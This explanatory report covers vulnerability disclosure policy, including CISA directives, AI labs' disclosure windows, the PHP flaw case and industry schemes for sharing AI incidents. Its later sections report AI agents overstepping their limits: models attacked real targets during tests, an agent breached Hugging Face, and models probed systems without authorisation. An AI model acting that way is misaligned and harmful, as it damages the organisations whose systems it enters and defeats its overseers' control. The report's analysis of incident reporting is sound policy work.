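CISA's 2020 directive took a practice from the security industry and made it compulsory inside the government. Before the directive was finished, PubKGroup reported that a companion draft from the White House budget office would hold each agency's chief information officer responsible. That may matter more than CISA's vague warning about non-compliance, because a named official would have to explain a missing policy. The directive places no duties on people who find vulnerabilities, and it gives them an address for their reports.

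The 2021 directive relied on the CVE programme much more directly. It set a deadline for agencies to fix the flaw behind each CVE identifier in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The 2026 directive, which followed Executive Order 14409, made the catalogue the formal trigger for federal deadlines, some as short as three days, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

A government has to choose carefully which part of a voluntary system to rely on. Evidence that attackers are using a flaw is a firmer basis for a legal deadline than the severity scores in the National Vulnerability Database, which CISA could have used instead. According to an audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general, reported in *Policy Pulse*, those scores matched independent assessments only 12% of the time.

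The directives give legal effect to individual CVE records once CISA selects them. CVE's own rules are still not law, and the numbering authorities that write the records remain volunteers.

### One record, two legal positions

Suppose the maintainers of the image library are a numbering authority and publish a record for their flaw on time. No law made them join the programme, but if they had published late, the programme could have taken over the record or, after repeated breaches, revoked their status.

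On Thursday CISA learns that attackers are using the flaw, adds the identifier to its catalogue and sets a three-day deadline. A federal agency that runs the library is then legally required to deal with the flaw by Sunday, but a private hospital with the same copy is not. At the Black Hat conference in August, Cerkovnik said that security leaders should think about how to persuade their superiors that never patching a given flaw is an option, but the agency no longer has that option once CISA lists the flaw.

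If the maintainers had refused to issue an identifier, they could have delayed the agency's deadline but probably not prevented it. Once a flaw is public, the authority with the best claim to assign its identifier has 72 hours to respond. If it declines or stays silent, a Root decides whether there is a vulnerability and, if so, has another authority assign the identifier within a further 72 hours. Under these rules, a refusal delays the identifier by about six days at most, but the process can take longer in practice. In IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026), Eylam Milner, whose company Echo is a numbering authority, complained that some flaws wait weeks or months for an identifier, depending on who assigns it.

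A finder who disagrees with the authority about a flaw that isn't public yet has to go through the programme's dispute procedure, and the 72-hour limits don't apply. The federal deadline can't start during the dispute, because there is nothing to list in the catalogue.

Mistakes in the voluntary system can also create legal duties. Minutes from October 2022 record a dispute over CVE-2022-28958, a vulnerability in CISA's catalogue that a researcher argued wasn't real (CVE Program, 2022). If he was right, agencies were legally required to repair a flaw that did not exist. CISA's own decision on whether to list a flaw is meant to catch such errors, but it would have failed to catch this one.

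The argument about bundling matters to the government for the same reason. If one record covers five flaws and attackers use only one, CISA can't set a deadline for that flaw alone by citing the record's identifier. A rule against bundling would make a federal directive more precise, even though the rule would bind only the programme's members.

### Compulsion by contract

Private companies can also make a standard compulsory if others can't do business without them. The large card companies back PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle card payments. A shop accepts the standard through its contract with the bank that processes its payments. Among other things, the shop must install critical security patches within a month of release. If it doesn't comply, the bank can pass on charges from the card companies and may eventually stop processing its payments.

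A shop can in theory refuse to follow PCI DSS, the card companies' security standard, and take only cash. That would ruin most shops, so PCI DSS comes closer to being binding than anything in the CVE rules. The card companies needed no statute because they control something almost every merchant needs. An AI coalition would need similar control over frontier developers, but a CVE identifier is worth much less to a developer than card payments are to a shop.

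The US government has comparable power as a customer. As CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales promised new security standards for the government's technology suppliers. PubKGroup's *CISA’s Wales Promises New Software Vendor Standards* reported that these might require suppliers to have disclosure policies, as CISA already required of agencies. In March 2025 the House of Representatives passed the Federal Contractor Cybersecurity Vulnerability Reduction Act, which would add such a requirement to the purchasing rules for federal contractors. The House vote alone doesn't bind contractors, but an agency can put the requirement in its own contracts without waiting for Congress.

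A purchasing condition of this kind would require AI companies that sell models to the government to accept reports about flaws in their own products, because they maintain the models they supply. It would not govern what they do with the thousands of flaws their models find in other people's software. The directives and PCI DSS don't govern this either, because their duties fall on maintainers and users. Of the arrangements described here, only the CVE pilot sets out how an AI company should act as a finder, and it will run for six months unless the programme extends it.

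## How do AI laboratories disclose the flaws their models find in other people's software?

Outside the CVE pilot, an AI company that finds a flaw in someone else's code follows its own policy. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would cut its disclosure deadline by two-thirds for serious flaws and by half for others.

### Anthropic's shorter window

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) replaces the 90-day disclosure window with 30 days for high- or critical-severity flaws and 45 days for all others. The new windows apply to reports made on or after 1 January 2027. If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Once a patch is out, it will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing full technical details. The window for a flaw that attackers are already using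 remains seven days.

Suppose Anthropic reports a critical flaw in the image library on 4 January 2027 and nobody replies. On 19 January it takes the report to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which has 15 days to find someone who can fix the flaw. Anthropic publishes on 3 February. Under the old policy, the coordinator would not have heard about the flaw until 3 February, and Anthropic would have published on 4 April.

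The maintainers can change these dates by replying. If they are making progress as the deadline approaches, they can ask for 14 more days, until 17 February. If they release a patch on 20 January, Anthropic can announce the flaw at once but would normally hold back the full details until 19 February. Anthropic also generally defers to maintainers when they disagree with it about severity, so a maintainer who rates the flaw as medium could gain 15 days. Once there is credible evidence of attacks, however, the seven-day window applies whatever the rating.

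Anthropic will also negotiate a disclosure timeline for software that is hard to update, such as in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that can only be fixed by changing a technical specification. It reserves the right to adjust deadlines when a repair is exceptionally complex. The new disclosure windows don't cover AI findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects and sends the results straight to their maintainers.

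Anthropic gives two reasons for the change. The old norms assumed that people wrote fixes at human speed, but models can now help write them. The norms also assumed that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon, but when one model can find a flaw, another model is increasingly likely to find it too.

The second reason has better support, although Anthropic gives no figure for how often rediscovery happens. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a possible case. Two days before a hacking contest in Berlin, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw found with GPT-5.5, and five of the six registered Firefox entries then withdrew. Several contestants may have found the same flaw, or they may have withdrawn for other reasons.

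The evidence for faster fixes is weaker. A model can draft a patch quickly, but someone still has to check that it doesn't break the programs that depend on the library. By early November, one in eight of Anthropic's reports had led to a fix. That share understates maintainers' speed because many of the reports were recent, but it is little evidence that fixes now keep pace with discovery.

The window also starts only when Anthropic sends its report, so a flaw waiting to be reported has no deadline. By 2 November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of its models' findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route, according to Anthropic's tally. Some of the others were already known, and some were waiting because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report them. If rediscovery is as common as Anthropic believes, a flaw is as dangerous while it waits to be reported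 as it is during the window.

### OpenAI and Project Zero

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadline and usually requires the maintainer's explicit consent before OpenAI publishes a flaw. OpenAI may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the maintainer can't be reached or hasn't acted with appropriate diligence, or if OpenAI considers publication essential to protect itself, its users or the public. It may also inform a body such as CISA instead of the public.

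When OpenAI announced this approach in June 2025, it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take maintainers longer to resolve. Anthropic made much the same forecast but reached the opposite conclusion, because it was thinking about how little time attackers would need. In October 2026, OpenAI asked maintainers, researchers and operators how long disclosure windows should be, so it may no longer be sure of its approach.

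Google's Project Zero, a team that has looked for flaws in widely used software since 2014, did much to make 90 days the customary deadline for fixing a flaw before its details are published. *Policy and Disclosure: 2025 Edition* kept that deadline and added an early notice. About a week after reporting a flaw, the team publicly names the affected company and product and gives the deadline, but no technical details.

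| | Anthropic, from 2027 | OpenAI, 2025 | Project Zero, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal window | 30 or 45 days | None | 90 days |
| Extra time | 14 days on request, if work is progressing | No deadline to extend | 14 days, if a fix is about to appear |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | May publish without consent | 7 days, with a possible 3 more |
| Full details after a patch | Normally 30 days later | No set interval | 30 days later, if the patch met the deadline |
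| No reply | Coordinator after 15 days, then publication | May publish or inform others | Publication at the deadline |

### Publication as a penalty

A company that misses a deadline to fix a flaw has to explain to its customers why they are still exposed to a problem it has known about for weeks. It also has to rush out the fix it had put off, and its competitors will probably mention the delay to those customers.

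But publication without a patch also harms users, so a responsible finder would rather not carry out the threat. The maintainer knows this and may doubt that the finder will. Announcing a fixed date makes the threat more credible, because backing down would then damage the finder's reputation. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* describes a quarrel between Google and Microsoft in 2015, after Google disclosed a vulnerability under its rigid 90-day policy. The quarrel was unpleasant for both companies, but it showed other software makers that Google would keep to its deadline.

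The best-known evidence that publishing flaws speeds up patches dates from 2010. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities. They estimated that once a flaw was public, the chance that a company would release a patch at any given moment rose to nearly two and a half times its previous level. Companies also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than makers of closed software.

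The study compared flaws that finders published with flaws they didn't, and the two groups may have differed in ways that the statistics missed. It also measured the effect of publication, whereas a deadline is supposed to work earlier, through the fear of publication, so applying the result to deadlines requires a further inference. The data come from the early 2000s, when a software company might receive a handful of reports and could assign engineers to them. A volunteer with forty reports may fear publication just as much but be unable to patch any faster.

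Anthropic has not always published flaws when its 90-day deadline passed. In June 2026, VulnCheck counted ten findings that were past the deadline and still unpublished, and another 168 that would reach it within 30 days. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet published some high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and gave their maintainers 30 more days. The extension was probably better for users than publishing serious flaws with no fix, but it also showed maintainers that the deadline could stretch to 120 days or more.

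Anthropic keeps a public ledger that lets outsiders follow its disclosures. For each finding, it publishes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the details that doesn't reveal them. When the details come out, anyone can recompute the hash to check that Anthropic hasn't altered them. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Critics can use it to embarrass Anthropic over a missed deadline, but nobody can make the company publish the details.

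### Project Glasswing and the 129,000 flaws

Anthropic's policy covers the flaws that Anthropic itself finds. The partners in Project Glasswing, its access programme for Mythos, have found far more. They decide what to do with their findings under their own policies and their agreements with Anthropic.

According to Tech Brew, an Anthropic spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the partners themselves had initially asked for the confidentiality that Anthropic loosened in May. Their request was understandable because a list of unfixed flaws in a bank's systems is useful to anyone trying to steal from it. The loosening mattered because secrecy about a flaw in shared code leaves every other user of that code uninformed.

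The partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. That figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times as high. This multiplier is hard to check, and it would be too high if the partners that answered had found the most. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source code found another 5,500 vulnerabilities between April and October.

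Even the lower figure, for four months, exceeds the roughly 96,000 CVE records forecast for the whole of 2026. The two numbers can both be right, because a flaw can count in the survey and never receive a CVE identifier:

- Many flaws are probably in software that a partner wrote for its own use. No outsider runs it, so nobody needs a public name for its flaws.
- Two partners that search the same library may each count the same flaw.
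- A public record normally appears only when the flaw does, and many of the flaws found in July may still have been secret months later.
- Some fixes ship without an advisory or an identifier.

By 2 November, Anthropic's own tally listed 230 CVE records, fewer than one for every twenty flaws reported. It also listed 503 advisories on GitHub, some for the same flaws. The survey and the CVE count therefore measure different things, so the survey is not evidence that the CVE programme lost 129,000 records.

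In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme into the Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. The Defense tier covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, and individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities can apply. The Red Team tier is open only to organisations and also allows authorised attacks on their own or their clients' systems. Glasswing's existing members move into the Specialized tier, which has the fewest restrictions and covers safety-critical systems such as power grids and flight systems. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet this tier's members, and Anthropic could presumably remove any that broke a disclosure policy.

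### The PHP case

Patch the Planet, OpenAI's main programme for open-source software, pairs the company's models with security firms. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week the firm's engineers found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects, proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 issues. The programme's best-known finding came later, in PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites.

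PHP's maintainers had known since 2024 that the language could behave badly when it ran out of memory, but they had not found a way to exploit this or fix it completely. On 30 July 2026, at the PHP Foundation's request, the Californian security firm Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, 2026). Within two weeks, a Calif researcher had found a way to attack a website without a password.

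Calif told the PHP project about the flaw on 11 August, according to the firm's timeline in OKdiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026). Eight days later another firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw, which it reported on 24 August. This is much better evidence of rediscovery than the Firefox withdrawals. But Wiz used Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Calif had used, so the case doesn't show how quickly someone with a weaker model would have found the flaw.

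The fix required major changes to the PHP engine and came out on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. Anthropic's new 30-day window would have expired on 10 September, or on 24 September with the usual extension, though Anthropic would presumably have treated PHP as an exceptionally complex case. Even with help from frontier models and some of the world's largest technology companies, PHP needed more than twice the 30-day limit.

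The secret held until the last two days. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) relays the PHP Foundation's account, with times in UTC:

- **20 October, about 15:00:** the CVE identifiers for the two flaws begin to spread on forums and social media, without technical details but with false claims about their severity.
- **19:30:** the PHP project announces that it will release the fix at 14:00 on 21 October, a day earlier than planned.
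- **About 20:00:** Calif accidentally publishes a video of the attack. It deletes the video, but copies circulate.
- **21 October, 07:41:** Chainguard, a company that had received the patch in advance to prepare its own products, releases software containing the fix more than six hours early.

The man behind one of the first posts later apologised. He had no connection to the organisations involved and didn't know there was an embargo. His contact had told him there wasn't one, and her contact had told her the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*.

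Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release, saying he had consulted several other researchers, made the fix available to everyone and told the group immediately. The Foundation replied that attackers could now study the fix while most users were still waiting for theirs. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* makes a similar complaint about another company, which switched on a network-wide filter against the attack before the agreed time. Attackers can send test requests to such a filter and work out the flaw from what it blocks.

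Chainguard received public criticism, and the Foundation could leave it off the list next time. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* describes coordinated disclosure as a process that isn't legally binding and works because the participants want it to. The arrangement held for ten weeks because enough of them did, and failed once the group had grown to include people with less to lose.

The damage was smaller than many had feared. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports millions of attempted attacks in the following three weeks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Some experts thought the threat was overblown because the attack is difficult outside a demonstration, so the embargo can't fully explain the low number of break-ins. The embargo was also incomplete. According to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026), Amazon's monitoring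 system caught attempts to use the flaws before the flaws were public, and Amazon couldn't tell how the attackers had learned of them.

### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI turned the experience into a proposed procedure for critical flaws in software that many products depend on. As Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, explains, it has five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix, then use frontier models to look for ways around it.
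2. Affected organisations get a head start, for example to adapt the fix to an older release or prepare a filter.
3. Those responding bring in governments.
4. Once the fix and the plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

Whether an organisation hears about a flaw early depends on its role in protecting others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can keep a secret. Maintainers make the final decision. The group would reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaked, attackers began using it, or stalled repairs put users at greater risk.

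The plan doesn't set a length for the window or a penalty for a company in Chainguard's position. Its fourth stage also expands the group that gets early notice shortly before release, the point at which the PHP secret leaked. OpenAI has asked for advice on how to weigh early notice against the risk of a leak. A smaller group would make a leak less likely, but more hosting companies would then learn about the flaw at the same time as attackers.

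### What maintainers object to

The PHP Foundation had one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, its director told Reuters, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026). Some of them worked through weekends on the fix. PHP is one of the better-known open-source projects, and a smaller one may depend on a single volunteer with another job.

A maintainer can lose an evening to a false report. Cloudflare found that Mythos produced many false positives, especially in C and C++ software, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the Anthropic findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent most of its reports without this review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

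Both companies say they try to limit the burden. In *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI promises that security engineers will review findings before maintainers see them and that each engagement will begin in consultation with the maintainer. Anthropic includes a suggested patch where possible and tries to agree on a pace before sending a project many reports. It also offers maintainers free access to its models. These measures help with checking and drafting, but maintainers still have to decide whether to trust the results.

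The shorter window intensifies the dispute about time. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) assures anyone who has just received a report that they have time to assess it and "get to decide what to do next". A 30-day window leaves maintainers less room to decide, and Anthropic concedes that its change may put more pressure on them.

In April 2026, the maintainer Jeremy Stanley wrote on a security mailing list that he was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw an AI model had found, and to stop keeping such reports secret. Coopersmith (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that other maintainers similarly flooded with reports seemed to agree, citing the Linux kernel and three widely used programs that run the internet's address system.

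If maintainers repair flaws in public from the first day, the finder's deadline for publishing them has no effect, because they are already public. Hospitals and hosting companies would also lose the head start that OpenAI wants to give them. That may be acceptable for an ordinary flaw in a small library, since it reduces paperwork, but with PHP, everyone would have known where to look for ten weeks before a fix was available.

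### House rules or a standard?

Anthropic and OpenAI risk only criticism if they ignore their own disclosure policies. Anthropic says it "aims to" meet most of its targets, and it changed its disclosure windows with a single announcement and about six weeks' notice. OpenAI reserves the right to change or depart from its policy, and states that the policy creates no contract and that nobody may rely on it.

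The maintainers who receive Anthropic's reports never agreed to its 30-day deadline, and they can't avoid publication by declining to take part. They lose more by refusing the deadline than Anthropic would, so in that sense it comes closer to binding them than to binding Anthropic.

One company's policy can still become a shared custom. Project Zero chose its 90-day window on its own, and enough other finders copied it that Tech Brew described it as typical. Finders may also copy Anthropic's 30 days, particularly if rediscovery keeps increasing. For now, the three policies set quite different windows. This fits the description of disclosure timing by Syed and Khan (2026), in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, as a policy decision rather than a universal timer.

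The companies share the habit of telling the maintainer privately first and, in most cases, having a person check the finding before sending it. The CVE pilot already makes both a condition of membership. Each company still sets the length of its own disclosure window. A customer or regulator that wanted to make Anthropic's 30 days compulsory would have to copy a dated version of the policy, because a rule that pointed to the current version would let Anthropic change the requirement.

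## How do AI companies share flaws and incidents in their own systems?

An AI company that finds a flaw in someone else's software can report it to the maintainer. When the flaw is in its own model, or its own agent has broken into another organisation, the company has to decide whom to tell outside the company. Rival developers' models may fail in the same way, and the organisation may not know about the break-in.

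Several groups want to organise this sharing. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit supported by the largest AI developers. The Coalition for Secure AI writes security guidance. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in July 2026, has drafted rules for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). More than 100 organisations also signed the August 2026 open letter on AI-driven attacks.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Coalition for Secure AI | SAFE, as drafted | August letter |
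|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Six large AI developers | Technology companies, including Google, IBM, Intel and Anthropic | Any developer, user, cloud provider or researcher that joins | More than 100 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| What they share | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Guidance and tools | Incidents and near misses | Nothing specific |
| With whom | Each other, in confidence | Everyone | The exchange, those affected and, in part, the public | Nobody in particular |
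| What a member must do | Nothing specific; sharing is voluntary | Nothing specific about incidents | Report within set deadlines and keep the evidence | Nothing |
| If it doesn't | No known penalty | No known penalty | No penalty beyond the loss of membership, at most | No penalty |

### Six developers in confidence

The Frontier Model Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced an agreement that lets them exchange security information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, the agreement covers:

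- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including information about who may be responsible.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking or acting autonomously.

The Forum reports that its members have shared information of all these kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and have used it to improve their safeguards. It doesn't publish how many items they exchange, so outsiders can't tell how often members share information or whether all six contribute.

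The Forum's director, Meserole, told a US House subcommittee in June that every member had signed the agreement, which he called voluntary (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). The Forum's public descriptions of the agreement mention no flaws that members must share, no deadlines and no penalties.

The agreement only partly fits an event like the Hugging Face breach. A member could share the details as evidence of a worrying capability, but the agreement is between six developers, and the victim of a breach usually isn't one of them. The Frontier Model Forum treats incident reporting as separate from information sharing. In an issue brief, it defines an incident report as a formal notice to a government body about a specific event, usually because a law or an order requires one. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange in which the parties decide what is useful.

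Companies have a practical reason to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting. Slides published by NIST advise against designing sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. If every message to a rival might start a legal deadline, lawyers would want to approve each one, and engineers would probably send fewer.

Sharing among rivals also has legal risks, because competition authorities are wary of private exchanges between large competitors. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. He also argued for strengthening existing channels instead of creating new institutions, and for sharing a few useful signals instead of many reports. Two months later, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a new institution with a long list of reportable events.

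The Forum's agreement helps only the companies that have signed it. A jailbreak in the Forum's collection may also work on a smaller company's model, but if that company hasn't signed, it won't hear about the jailbreak from the Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

### Guidance and letters

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a project of OASIS Open, a standards body. Intel, Google and IBM are among its founding members, and people from IBM and Anthropic chair its technical steering committee. Its working groups write guidance on particular problems. According to CoSAI, one group extends established methods for securing the software supply chain to AI and covers the risks of using a model that somebody else trained.

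A company could follow all of this guidance without telling anyone about an incident. But it may still matter later, because a customer can more easily cite a standards body's document in a contract than a company's blog post.

The August letter brings together companies from competing groups, but it doesn't commit them to reporting flaws or designate anyone to receive reports.

The Open Secure AI Alliance grew out of an earlier letter in which more than 200 technology companies asked the White House to support open-source AI. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI and Google signed the letter. Neither had joined the Alliance by October, so signing a letter is a poor guide to whether a company will accept membership rules.

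### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Alliance on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It grew from about two dozen founding members to more than 120 within eight days, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Members include Microsoft, Cisco, the security company CrowdStrike, Visa and Hugging Face. In September, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took over the Alliance's governance, according to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026).

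Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had still not joined the Alliance as of October. All four belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose other two members, Amazon and Microsoft, also contribute to the Alliance. The two companies whose agents had caused the best-known incidents are among the four that belong only to the Forum.

So far, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance have mostly shared software. Hugging Face contributed a file format for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Amazon contributed a language for writing access rules, and Microsoft contributed a toolkit for testing AI systems for risks. The Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invites members to contribute tools, work on shared standards and help shape guidance for regulators.

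The Linux Foundation vets applicants, but expulsion from the Alliance would be a weak threat because an expelled company could still use open-source tools. Anthropic has more leverage over its partners because it controls their access to Mythos.

At a conference in Prague, a questioner suggested to Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, that members might not share information with rivals. Weatherford conceded that some would ask whether sharing was best for their company, and said success depended on the participants. When asked why OpenAI was absent, he said several other big companies were absent too and hundreds of applicants were waiting to be vetted. Tech.eu doesn't report him saying whether OpenAI had applied.

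Weatherford also said that Nvidia wanted to "get ahead of the conversation" in Washington about new AI laws. A working voluntary scheme could help Nvidia argue that a law is unnecessary, but it could equally give legislators a model for one.

### What SAFE would require

Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led drafting of SAFE, and the Alliance published the draft for comment on 4 August. SAFE is the only one of these schemes with specific reporting deadlines.

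#### Reportable events

Members would have to report an incident if an AI system did any of the following, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026):

- got into somebody else's system, or exploited it, without authorisation;
- breached confidential information;
- kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission.

Certain near misses would count too, and the intent of the operator or the system would not matter. Under one clause, "believing that an environment was simulated" may explain an incident but doesn't remove the duty to report it. The clause covers what happened at Anthropic, whose models attacked real targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet.

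#### Deadlines

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Tell the organisations affected | As soon as possible |
| Tell customers about a credible exposure of data | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a first, confidential report | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | 30 days |
| Give an update on repairs | 90 days |

Suppose a developer learns on Thursday 7 January 2027 that an agent it was testing has copied files from a hospital's server. It should tell the hospital at once. If its own customers' files may also be exposed, it has until Sunday to tell them. SAFE receives a confidential report by Wednesday 13 January, and the public gets a preliminary account by 6 February and the update on repairs by 7 April.

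These dates are based on the assumption that the deadlines run from the day the developer learns of the incident. If they ran from the day of the incident, a company that discovered an old incident in its logs would already be late, which would give it a reason not to search them.

The public report is the easiest step to avoid. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the draft as making the 30-day duty "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". A company's lawyers could nearly always find such a constraint after a serious breach. The published accounts mention no comparable exception for the confidential report, so SAFE might learn a good deal that the public doesn't.

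Large companies already work to similar deadlines. US listed companies have four business days to disclose a cyber incident once they decide it is material, and EU data-protection law generally gives organisations 72 hours to tell a regulator about a breach. A company that already meets such deadlines could probably meet SAFE's without many new staff.

#### Evidence and review

Members would also have to keep a record of each incident, including the prompts, the agent's actions and tool calls, its permissions and passwords, any human approvals, and the versions of the model and its safeguards. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, to an aircraft's flight recorder.

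According to THE Journal, reviewers would look beyond the model and ask whether a cloud, testing or data supplier had undermined a control the developer relied on. For example, a developer may assume its test network is closed when a supplier has left a connection open. Both companies may have followed their own procedures, and neither would find the cause alone.

SAFE would then turn repeated failures into recommendations. After unintended access to real systems, it might recommend:

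- blocking an agent's network access unless somebody has allowed it;
- keeping a list of permitted targets;
- having someone independent check that a test environment is isolated;
- stopping an agent automatically when it's unclear what it may do.

An independent check might well have caught Anthropic's configuration error before the tests began. SAFE could also publish these recommendations as reusable tests and detection rules, so companies could check whether they had adopted them.

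#### Governance and the consultation

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) promises independent governance in which no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. The same process would apply to open and proprietary systems. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

In August, Nvidia's deputy security chief, Julien Soriano, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined, which makes his statement less reassuring. In early September the Alliance still listed SAFE as its current request for comments, and it doesn't appear to have adopted a final version since.

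### What SAFE lacks

SAFE's designers modelled it on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which American pilots confidentially report mistakes and near misses. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, used the system after he misunderstood a radio call and clipped restricted airspace. He explains in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that his report went to NASA, which cannot punish pilots, rather than to the aviation regulator. NASA protected his identity, and reporting promptly gave him limited immunity.

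TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* (2026) notes that the regulator waives penalties only for inadvertent violations reported within ten days. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. Even so, pilots and others have filed more than a million reports.

SAFE offers its members no formal legal protection. A developer that reported the hospital incident would create a detailed account of its own failure, which the hospital's lawyers would want to obtain. The Linux Foundation says SAFE will respect existing legal obligations, so members shouldn't expect confidentiality to override a court order.

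Removing names from incident reports would protect an AI company less than it protects a pilot. Thousands of pilots could have strayed into the same airspace, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of the model and the test might be enough to identify the company.

The draft also doesn't provide for an audit comparing members' reports with their logs. Justin Flores, commenting on Accascina's article, pointed out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft whether or not the pilot reports anything. Nobody outside a developer can similarly see its test servers. Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least offer a common system of record.

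Outsiders find some incidents. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported "sustained, potentially harmful activity" by OpenAI and Anthropic models against real people and organisations, according to Muncaster. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that companies disclosed some breakouts only after independent researchers discovered them. But such discoveries depend on who happens to be looking, and outsiders will rarely catch a near miss.

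A member that missed the four-day deadline would face no fine. The Linux Foundation describes SAFE as a way to learn, with no focus on blame or enforcement. The other members could at most criticise or expel a member that failed to report, and a member could also resign before its report was due. SAFE's "duty to report" is therefore a membership rule, and OpenAI and Anthropic would not have had to report the incidents that prompted the draft to SAFE.

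Boitano's comparison with flight recorders also mixes two aviation systems. After a crash, investigators have legal power to obtain the recorder. The confidential system that SAFE copies doesn't handle accidents. SAFE would rely on volunteers for the kind of evidence that crash investigators can demand, and those volunteers wouldn't have the immunity that pilots receive.

Accascina objects mainly to who runs the exchange. He wants public institutions to help define incidents and distribute the lessons, because those definitions will be hard to change after the pilot phase. He also proposes keeping reports confidential but making lessons public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. The company involved could correct errors but would not be the only judge of whether publication was safe, which would close much of the gap in the 30-day clause.

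A government could add the penalties SAFE lacks without adopting all of SAFE. In November, Trump's AI task force discussed national standards for incident reports, and SAFE's list of events and deadlines is specific enough to copy. The confidential exchange would be harder to copy, since companies may speak less freely to a body whose rules carry fines.

### The companies that stayed out

In September, ETV Bharat (2026), citing The Information, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to open a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or in early 2027. It would be separate from the government and would set practical criteria for the companies' public safety commitments. The companies had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, about leading it. They hadn't decided whether it should evaluate models itself.

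The idea resembles the US-backed standards body that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July. He compared that body to FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. The comparison only partly fits the reported plan, because US law requires most brokerage firms to belong to FINRA, while an AI company could decline to join the new authority.

The reported plan doesn't mention sharing incidents. It could still affect SAFE, because three companies setting their own criteria have less reason to accept deadlines that Nvidia and its partners wrote.

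### What vendors promise outside researchers

The coalitions cover what companies tell each other. An outside researcher who finds a flaw in a model depends on the disclosure policy, if any, of the company that sells it.

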